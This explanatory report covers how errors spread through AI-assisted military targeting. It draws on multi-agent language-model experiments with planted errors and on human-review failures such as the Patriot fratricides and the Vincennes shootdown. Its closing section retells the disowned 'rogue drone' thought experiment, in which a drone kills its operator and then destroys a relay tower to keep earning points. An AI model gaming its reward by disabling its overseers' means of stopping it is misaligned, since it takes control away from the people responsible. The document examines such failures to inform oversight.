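Two independent reports are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a building a 10 per cent chance of being a command post, or odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is nine times as likely if the building is a command post as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 9, a chance of 50 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 81 to 9, a chance of 90 per cent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the chance is still 50 per cent.

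This double counting can easily happen by accident. One agency writes a report based on an intercepted phone call, a second agency cites that report in its own summary, and the software puts both on the map. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes building one coherent picture from disparate data as a main contribution of military decision-support systems. Maven's sources also include phone locations, social media and infrared sensors. Software that combines them can recognise a repeated report only if the record of the report's origin has survived, so losing that record at one step can cause double counting at the next.

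Yu and colleagues measured how false information affects groups of agents that depend on one source. They gave the groups questions whose answers had to be pieced together from several documents. False information given to a single agent lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while false information in the material that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The largest of the three models they tested gave the best answers when the information was correct, but groups using it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared information was false.

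The experiment measured dependence on a shared source, which differs slightly from double counting. The agents did badly partly because none of them had the true information, and not necessarily because they took each other's agreement as confirmation. The practical result for a targeting cell is similar either way, since five programs that read the same wrong entry can agree on a wrong answer.

### From a checkable fact to a finished conclusion

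An error also becomes harder to find when later steps change its form. Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent took figures from company filings, the second calculated growth rates and ratios, the third turned the results into prose, and the fourth reviewed the text for consistency. Each agent after the first received only the text that the previous one had produced, so the fourth could not check the report against the filings.

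In one example, the first agent gives the aircraft maker Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates that costs rose by 8.3 per cent, and the third writes that Boeing faced significant cost pressure because of its supply chain. The reviewer approves the report as sound because its parts are consistent with each other.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the first agent's answers to 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. At every stage, the language model GPT-4o then looked for errors in the text without seeing the correct figures, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

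| Stage | Form of the error | Model judge | Number matching | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Researcher | Raw figure | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| 2. Analyst | Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| 3. Writer | Prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| 4. Reviewer | Approved report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the chain turned figures into calculations, and fell again when it turned calculations into prose. The reviewer neither raised nor lowered detection much. At the end of the chain, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors. Some of these may have dropped out of the text, because in a later run of a similar chain, about four in ten planted errors were missing from the final report even though nobody had checked anything.

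Better models found more errors, but even the strongest missed some. Singh and Pawar compared five models on the raw figures, where errors are easiest to find. The weakest found 51.4 per cent and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0 per cent. Singh and Pawar estimate that even the strongest would find only 60 to 65 per cent in the final report. Most of the models found nearly all the altered percentages, which often looked absurd. Altered dollar amounts were harder to find because a wrong amount can be entirely plausible. An outdated label that marks a building as a militia's office can be hard to detect for the same reason.

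A targeting chain could change an error in a similar way. Suppose the database still lists the clinic as a militia office. A planning program counts six militia sites in the district, including the clinic. A summary then describes the district as a command hub, and the software moves everything in it up the target list. An analyst can check in an hour whether the militia still uses one building, but to check whether the district is a command hub, the analyst would first have to identify the six sites behind that description.

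### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar also tested where checks work best in a chain built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without checks, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors remained in the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4 per cent remained, and with a check at each of the three handovers, 16.2 per cent did.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the final check, which could detect errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it to rewrite the report. In a kill chain, a final check that finds an error can stop the strike. The experiment supports checking early, but the gap between 58.4 and 16.2 per cent does not measure the difference that timing alone would make in a targeting cell.

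Singh and Pawar give a formula for the share of errors that should survive a chain of n agents with a check at each handover:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

Here s₁ is the share of errors that gets past the first check, s₂ the share that gets past the second, and so on. The three checks missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent of the errors. The formula predicts a survival rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or about 10.6 per cent, but the measured rate was 16.2 per cent.

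They attribute the gap to agents rewriting some numbers in ways the checks did not recognise, such as by rounding or changing units. Their counts suggest another reason. Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the second check finds errors that the first one missed as often as it finds errors in general, and it found them far less often. The first check missed about 85 of the 346 errors, and the other two together caught only about five of those. The second check's detection rate was 51.7 per cent, but the first had already found almost all the errors it caught.

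About 80 errors, or 23 per cent, escaped every check, more than twice what the formula predicts. The survival rate was lower, presumably because some of these errors disappeared from the text without being caught. The formula is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

### Independent and shared checks

The same problem affects any safety argument that rests on the number of checks. Suppose three checks each catch 80 per cent of errors. If they fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of errors, or 8 in 1,000, get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, the second and third checks add nothing, and 200 in 1,000 get through.

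Many more errors get through if the three checks share even a small blind spot. Suppose none of the checks can detect 5 per cent of errors, and they fail independently on the rest. If each check still catches 80 per cent of all errors, about 5.4 per cent get past all three, nearly seven times as many as with full independence. Improving the checks without removing the blind spot cannot bring this figure below 5 per cent.

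Models from different makers can also miss the same errors when used as checks. When Singh and Pawar compared models on the raw figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 errors and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. Both missed the same 45 errors, compared with about 23 expected if their failures had been unrelated, probably because some of the false figures were plausible to any reader without the filings.

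Checks that rely on the same source can all miss the same error. If a program that vets targets, a program that estimates civilian harm and an officer who reads the summary all rely on an entry that wrongly lists a clinic as a militia office, each may confirm the error. Their success rates on other errors don't show how likely they are to catch this one. Another check adds protection if it uses different evidence, such as a recent image or a phone call to someone who knows the street. A human reviewer who looks only at the software's display has no such evidence.

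### How far one error spreads

In many systems, agents report to a coordinator or all read one another's messages, rather than working in a simple chain. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false statement in six widely used software frameworks for groups of agents and counted how many agents relied on it. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted it, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. In the sixth, LangChain, 89.2 per cent did.

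These figures probably overstate what an ordinary mistake would do, because the researchers put the notice into the first agent's standing instructions, which language models normally follow, and the groups had only three or four members. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. By analogy, a wrong entry in a shared targeting database is more dangerous than the same mistake in one unit's notes.

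Xie and colleagues use a model from the study of epidemics to work out when an error will grow. It grows if agents pick it up from each other faster than they drop it. In symbols, the condition is

βρ(A) > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one other agent's message in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted it drops it again. A is a table that records which agent reads which. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly messages circulate in the group. For five agents who all read one another it is 4, for a coordinator who exchanges messages with four workers it is 2, and for two agents who read each other it is 1.

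While few agents hold the error, their number changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. With invented values of 0.2 for β and 0.3 for δ, that number grows by half per round among the five agents that all read one another and by a tenth in the group with a coordinator. Between the two agents, it shrinks by a tenth per round and the error dies out. More connections can therefore spread a mistake that would otherwise have died out, even if every agent is just as careful as before.

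In a one-way chain, an error can do damage without circulating, as long as each step passes it to the next. The condition therefore does not describe such chains. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition would imply that errors always fade, but the planted notice travelled through both chain-shaped frameworks. The part of a targeting system that runs from detection to strike resembles a chain, while the reports, summaries and shared maps around it form a network in which errors can circulate.

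Other evidence suggests that later agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields of knowledge. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. These agents had two advantages that the financial agents lacked. Each saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the questions concerned general knowledge, which a model may have learned in training. A model cannot have learned in training who moved into a building last month, so later steps in a targeting chain are likely to correct general mistakes more often than mistakes about a particular place.

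### When to check

Both planted-error experiments support checking early. Singh and Pawar's handover checks caught 266 errors, about 261 of them at the first check. Xie and colleagues found that a correction at the second step came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth step after almost four. By the sixth step, other agents had built plans and documents on the mistake, and a correction had to counter all of them.

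The checks in the financial chain had the unusual advantage of comparing each number with a known correct value. They raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions and added about a second to the whole process. A targeting cell has no such values to check against. Its nearest equivalent is target vetting, in which an analyst can spend hours checking that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current.

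Finding an error is also easier than repairing its consequences. In 87 of the 266 cases, the check removed the wrong figure but the next agent failed to use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Similarly, if staff delete the militia office from a targeting system's database, the district may keep its high ranking until someone recalculates it, and the other five buildings may remain near the top of the list because of an outdated count.

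Early checks do little against records that become stale later. The entry for the militia office was correct when the analyst made it, so even the most careful vetting that day would have approved it. Catching this error requires checking a source more recent than the database shortly before the strike. A sensible process would check new entries before they spread and check the facts on the ground again before the strike. For a target found during operations, there may be time for only one of these checks.

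### Sensors and databases

Only part of the kill chain uses language models, and the experiments apply most directly to that part. An analyst who asks Maven's language model to summarise reports and then passes the summary to another program has built a chain much like those in the experiments. The percentages may still differ, because the financial chain was linear, used models that are now old, and worked in a field where facts are exact numbers, and because Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 15 per cent.

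The evidence on sensors is more limited. Pan and colleagues simulated a car with a camera, a laser scanner and a program that used their detections to locate other objects. They made the detectors fail at rates based on published tests in bad weather, for example 40 per cent for the camera and 25 per cent for the scanner in snow. They then predicted how many location errors would occur in the next 20 seconds. When bad weather came and went, a statistical model that accounted for errors spreading from detection to location predicted clearly better than standard models that ignored this. In constant weather, the models did about equally well. The results fit the idea that detection errors carry over into location errors, but the researchers had built the faults into the simulation.

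A sensor mistake in one frame may be gone in the next because new pictures keep arriving, and a laser scanner can make up for a blinded camera. This protection is lost once software turns a detection into a database entry, which stays until someone changes it. However, databases copy entries exactly, while language models can drop a hedge or add a made-up reason. A doubt entered in a dedicated field will therefore be preserved as long as later programs read that field. It is not publicly known whether Maven's programs do so.

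A wrong entry can also change which steps come next. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026), a study of agents that work with documents and spreadsheets, points out that uncertain information can change how a system divides and assigns its work. In a targeting cell, a mistaken flag on the clinic might send a drone to watch it. The drone would record people arriving at all hours and cars stopping briefly at the door, and software that already lists the building as a militia office could count each visit as further evidence. No public experiment has measured how often this happens in a military system.

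## Human approval that does not catch the error

Armed forces treat a person's approval as the last protection against errors that software has missed. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes the person in the loop as a natural fail-safe. The weapon stops after each task and waits, so an operator who sees it going wrong can halt it before it does more damage. This works only if the operator notices the error, and operators can miss one for several reasons.

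### Why reviewers approve errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. For example, software might label a building a barracks while the drone video next to the label shows children's swings in the yard. An analyst shows automation bias if they have time to watch the video but approve the strike anyway because the software is usually right. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) counts this among the best-documented biases in people's use of machines and notes that it grows stronger under the stress and pressure typical of war.

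Three other problems can lead to the same approval. The analyst may have only ten seconds to watch the video and miss the swings. The video may show only a roof, while everything else on the screen comes from the same wrong database entry. Trusting the label is then reasonable, because nothing available contradicts it. Or the analyst may have seen correct labels for so many hours, or identified so few buildings without help, that the swings no longer stand out.

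A simple formula shows how these problems combine:

share of errors caught = q × i × r

Here q is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer questions, i is the share of those questioned that the available information could expose, and r is the share of those that the reviewer recognises and stops in time. Automation bias lowers q, a lack of independent information lowers i, and haste or lost skill mainly lowers r. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the reviewer catches 16 per cent of errors. Raising r to 1 by allowing more time would increase this to only 20 per cent, while raising i to 0.9 with better information would increase it to 36 per cent. If the reviewer has no independent information, i is zero and the reviewer catches no errors, regardless of time or vigilance.

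### The British Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Military writers call a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the plane descending towards its base. The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The symbol on the crew's screen indicated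 that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

The crew could check this with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

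The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the ministry. ARI gives the operator less than ten seconds, but the ministry's figure is more reliable because the British board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides. The crew's instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had trained them on generic threats but not on spotting false alarms. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

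Automation bias explains only part of this. The crew had been taught to trust the software, but they also had very little evidence against it. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the classification, yet a missing reply was already one of the software's criteria for a hostile missile. The crew therefore had less independent support for their decision than they must have thought.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, and they had no quick way to find out whether it was.

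### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any further launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this precaution failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the incidents.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries remained in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting kept them from firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and followed the same aircraft.

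At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who was in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the order removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired automatically. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

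Hawley believes that the director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot it in the heat of the moment. Either way, he was unaware of what the machine was about to do, so he did not knowingly approve a shot. Automation bias may also have made him too ready to believe the false track. The standby rule added a human step without giving the people involved new information about the target or a clear warning of what the step would do.

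Accounts of the crews' responsibility differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley dismisses this as hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He is not a neutral judge, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the British finding that instructors taught crews to trust the system supports him.

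### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no ballistic missile caused damage or casualties. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

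Together with the two friendly aircraft, this makes eleven engagements. Because of the base-rate problem, almost one in five of the system's engagements was a fratricide, even though it attacked a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 sorties. Automatic fire with little human involvement suits heavy missile attacks, which the board noted Patriot was designed for. It was much more dangerous in Iraq, where nearly everything in the air was friendly. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

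The board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It was "puzzled" that nobody had permanently fixed the problem. It also found that air defence systems shared much less information than commanders assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third shortcoming was a way of operating that did not fit the war. To correct it, the board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training.

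Giving operators more control helps only if they can tell what they are looking at. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because Patriot's identification problems left crews little time or information to overrule the system.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, took the more drastic step of barring batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. A human check that stops every mistaken shot can therefore also stop necessary ones. Patriot made no further launches, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas it protected.

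### Long watches and lost skills

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, whose command was responsible for air defence training, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do this. People are poor at watching a machine for long periods when nothing unusual happens. When something goes wrong, they notice late and need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene.

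Operators also lose skills when they rely on automation for a long time. An operator who rarely classifies a track by hand has little practice when the software gets one wrong, and the cases that most need a human decision are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator. Hawley therefore argues, against a common belief, that more automation does not reduce the expertise required. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced both the experience of Patriot crews and their training, and its own board later criticised the remaining training for relying on "rote drills".

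Military planners often divide work by what people do best and what machines do best. According to Bode, critics of this approach have long objected that automating a task to remove a human weakness can create new ones, such as the well-documented difficulty of staying vigilant. She warns that a person who joins only at the end of the process may be "ornamental", giving an impression of control without affecting the decision.

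The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, and begun teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, Hawley found that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

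Hawley does not oppose automatic fire. In a mass missile attack, an operator who distrusts the machine and intervenes too often could let missiles through. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, which is harder than teaching them always to trust it or always to doubt it.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the official investigation, as Ding recounts it, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

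This is almost the reverse of automation bias. If the crew had accepted the altitude readings, they would have had a strong reason to hold fire. They also had more time than the crew that fired on the Tornado, since about four minutes passed between the plane's appearance on radar and the decision to shoot.

Investigators first blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to an event they expect, here an Iranian air attack. The crew had reason to expect trouble because the ship had gone to investigate reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant vessels. Later studies put more weight on information overload and poor displays. The Aegis screen showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper during combat. They may also have confused the plane's shrinking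 distance with its altitude.

Another explanation concerns track numbers, the labels Aegis gives to objects on radar. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who reconstructed the events, found evidence that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131. It then appears to have given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. When someone on the Vincennes asked about track 4474, the answer would have described the landing aircraft instead of the airliner. If so, the readings were accurate, but the system had not shown the crew which plane they described.

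Ding traces the accident to how the Navy and its contractor, RCA, developed the software. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, argued for an indicator of changes in altitude, but his managers refused. This is Jaffe's own account, given decades later, though he conceded that some of their objections were valid, since screen space was limited and the radar could not always measure such changes well. Navy officers reviewed the written specifications in a single meeting of a few hours, and by the time sailors could try the system, it was too late to change the basic design.

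Tests at sea had not exposed the problem. Government auditors found that crews could often predict the direction, timing and type of a test attack, partly because other aircraft left the area shortly before it began. Such a test can measure how quickly a crew shoots at an expected enemy, but not how well it recognises an airliner. Reviewers of AI-proposed targets need to be tested on sets of proposals that include some wrong ones, without being told which they are.

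### One target every 86 seconds

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was listed as speaking for the armed forces or a company that supplies them, so the hearing is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how targeting staff work.

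The US campaign against Iran averaged one target every 86 seconds on its first day. That rate alone does not show that targeting outran review, because reviewers work in parallel and each target can get far more than 86 seconds of attention.

The actual number of reviewers is not public, so this estimate assumes that 20 are on duty around the clock, which takes 40 people in twelve-hour shifts. Together they have 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes of working time a day, or about 29 person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

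Review time also differs between targets, which the average does not show. Suppose 900 of the targets come from lists that staff prepared earlier, and each receives a ten-minute recheck. This takes 9,000 minutes of reviewer time and leaves 19,800 for the 100 new targets, or more than three hours each. But if a new target is a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, all 20 reviewers would have to work on it at once to fit in three hours of work. Proposals may also arrive in bursts. If 300 arrive within an hour, the same team has only four minutes for each.

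When staff prepared a target earlier, the time spent reviewing it on the day is an even weaker measure of the review's quality. If analysts have already studied a building for weeks, a few minutes with a new image could be enough to confirm that nothing has changed. But a reviewer could spend the full 29 minutes rereading an original file that is wrong or outdated and still approve the strike. The roughly twenty seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's proposals are more troubling, because they were the check itself, and hardly anyone could consult a second source in that time.

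To judge whether review was adequate, investigators would need to know which sources the reviewers consulted, how recent those sources were, and how often the reviewers rejected proposals. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the proposals may have been good or the reviewers may have approved everything. An exercise could help distinguish the two. If staff secretly added 50 false targets to a list and reviewers rejected 40, the reviewers would have caught 80 per cent of the planted errors.

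### A five-second minimum

In its 2026 paper, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay.

ARI bases the number on research into situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. According to its reading of this research, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, their understanding keeps improving until about seven, and further time adds less and less. One of the two studies it cites measured how long drivers in automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. A driver looks at the actual road, but a weapon's operator may see only a symbol that software has chosen. Five seconds may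 be enough to read that symbol but not to check whether it is correct.

The Patriot crew had about twelve times as long before firing on the Tornado, and the Vincennes crew had almost fifty times as long. Checking a clinic's address or getting a new satellite image takes far longer still. ARI accepts much of this objection. It calls the window a minimum precondition that does not guarantee meaningful oversight, and adds that operators need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who encourage them to question it.

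A short pause would be most useful when a machine is about to do something that nobody wants. The Patriot director in the F/A-18 case did not mean to fire. If the system had announced the launch and waited five seconds, he might have stopped it, even without knowing that the track was false. The warning would have to be unmistakable, and the law would have to specify what happens if the operator does nothing. If the weapon fires in that case, the person is only on the loop, although ARI intends its rule to make human approval the normal case.

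Five seconds can be too long for missile defence. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers five kilometres in that time, which may leave a ship's last line of defence too little time to respond. ARI's exemption addresses this objection but greatly narrows the rule. It would probably cover Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, including the Patriot batteries of 2003. The rule would also change little for Maven, because a person already approves every strike it proposes. A drone that has lost its radio link has no operator to use the five seconds, so it could not attack without a waiver. ARI itself considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy.

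The rule would therefore mainly affect new offensive weapons that still have a working link to an operator. ARI also sees a benefit in making commanders justify each exception, because removing people from a decision then becomes a deliberate choice. If commanders could waive the rule freely, this benefit would be weaker.

ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before it buys them. Each system would come with a document describing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Certification would address problems that a reviewer cannot solve in seconds, provided that someone acts on the findings. Operational tests before the 2003 war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to Ding, the flaw remained uncorrected and operators' training did not cover it.

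## Systems that carry out an order in a way the commander did not mean

A system can attack the correct target in a way the commander did not mean. Suppose a commander sees a truck full of rockets on an empty road and orders a drone to destroy it. The drone follows the truck for twenty minutes and hits it in a crowded market. The order was genuine and the drone did not malfunction, but the commander had assumed the strike would happen on the empty road, and the order did not include that condition.

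In an instruction error, the system carries out the order as given, but the action departs from the order's purpose. In a malfunction, the machine fails to do what its instructions require, for example because a rudder jams. In disobedience, a person or program acts against a clear instruction. Investigators can often tell these apart by checking the system's log to see whether each action followed from the instructions that people had entered.

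Scharre's broader category, loss of effective control, covers any behaviour that departs from the operator's intention, whether the cause is a bug, a hacker or a human mistake. To keep control, operators must be able to predict what the system will do where they use it, and to correct it when their prediction is wrong. The possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. An alarm clock set for 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. works perfectly and does little harm, but a weapon with a similar mistake in its settings could keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

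### Ambiguous orders

The order "Let nothing cross the bridge" could mean blocking the road or shooting at whatever comes along it. A soldier who sees an ambulance approaching will probably realise that the commander did not mean ambulances, and can ask. Armies also reduce misunderstandings by having subordinates explain an order back to the commander before acting.

Someone has to turn an order into settings for the weapon, such as a type of target, an area and a time. If the order is ambiguous, that person has to choose one meaning, perhaps without noticing that there was another. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, the operator may have meant those particular tanks or any tanks in that place, and the drones will act on whichever meaning the settings express.

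Instructions can also depend on conditions that nobody wrote down because they seemed obvious, as a 2025 accident with a US Navy drone boat shows.

### The drone-boat trials of 2025

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Manson's book on Project Maven, describes an accident on 23 June 2025, when support vessels were towing uncrewed boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test. The software that let the boats steer themselves was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that released its safety lock. Its software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, and the boat sped off while still tied to the towboat. It swerved from side to side, capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water. Another captain steered his vessel between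 the drone boat and the man in the water, who was picked up by a third towboat and escaped serious injury.

Keeping 80 metres away from everything is a sensible rule on the open sea, but a boat cannot obey it while tied to a towboat by a rope shorter than 80 metres. The rule does not explain why the boat later turned and raced towards the towboat, and the reasons remain unclear. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the boat, so the people closest to the danger could not correct the error.

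The public accounts of the cause are consistent but differ in detail. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop, in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, that a preliminary investigation found an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault caused the command. Manson reports that a safety investigation traced it to the operator on the dock. L3Harris, which made the software, said this operator was not its employee. The programme later added a physical button to block such accidental commands and made the boats clearly display their mode.

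In a second accident, in July, one drone boat stalled, and another rammed its side and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, and Dawn ran its report as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. The stall looks like a malfunction, but it is unclear whether the moving boat failed to detect the obstacle or had no suitable instruction for avoiding it, since the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.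 After the crash, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million.

Software often stops as a safety measure when it receives commands it cannot process, but stopping can create a new danger. In May 2025, during a launch of 30 drone boats running Anduril's software, the boats rejected their inputs and sat idle, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

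The programme behind the June test was not yet ready to put live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. By July 2026, the Navy had held the first live-fire training exercise with the type of boat that capsized the towboat, as Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*.

### When a number replaces the aim

Military aims such as "stop the missile attacks" are hard to measure, so staffs and software often work towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the aim. Suppose a targeting cell counts targets processed per day. In twelve hours, one analyst can process 72 fixed buildings, at ten minutes each, or four hidden missile launchers, at three hours each. Software that ranks the work to maximise the count will put the launchers last, even though the commander most wants them destroyed. Having the software maximise the targets' estimated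 value instead would help, but any error in the estimates would affect the ranking.

Most public measures of Maven's success are proxies of this kind. They include the number of targets struck, the size of the staff, and an anonymous official's estimate, relayed by CSIS, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. None of these figures measures whether the strikes achieved their military purpose. No public evidence shows that Maven's software optimises for these figures, but commanders who must report them have a reason to favour targets that are quick to process.

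The best-known story about a weapon pursuing a proxy goal describes something that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say on each attack and sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

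Hamilton then said that he had misspoken. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that he called the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military and said that the Air Force had never run such a test, real or simulated. Air Force Times's *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the test took place. The story is therefore not evidence of how any weapon has behaved, though Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible.

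Invented numbers can illustrate the thought experiment of a drone that attacks its own operator. Suppose each missile site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids attacks on 8 of 20 sites. A drone that obeys scores 120, and one that kills the operator and destroys every site scores 200. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second score to 100, which makes obeying better. But the drone can still score 200 by destroying the communications tower that relays the operator's orders, because each penalty covers only an action the designers anticipated.

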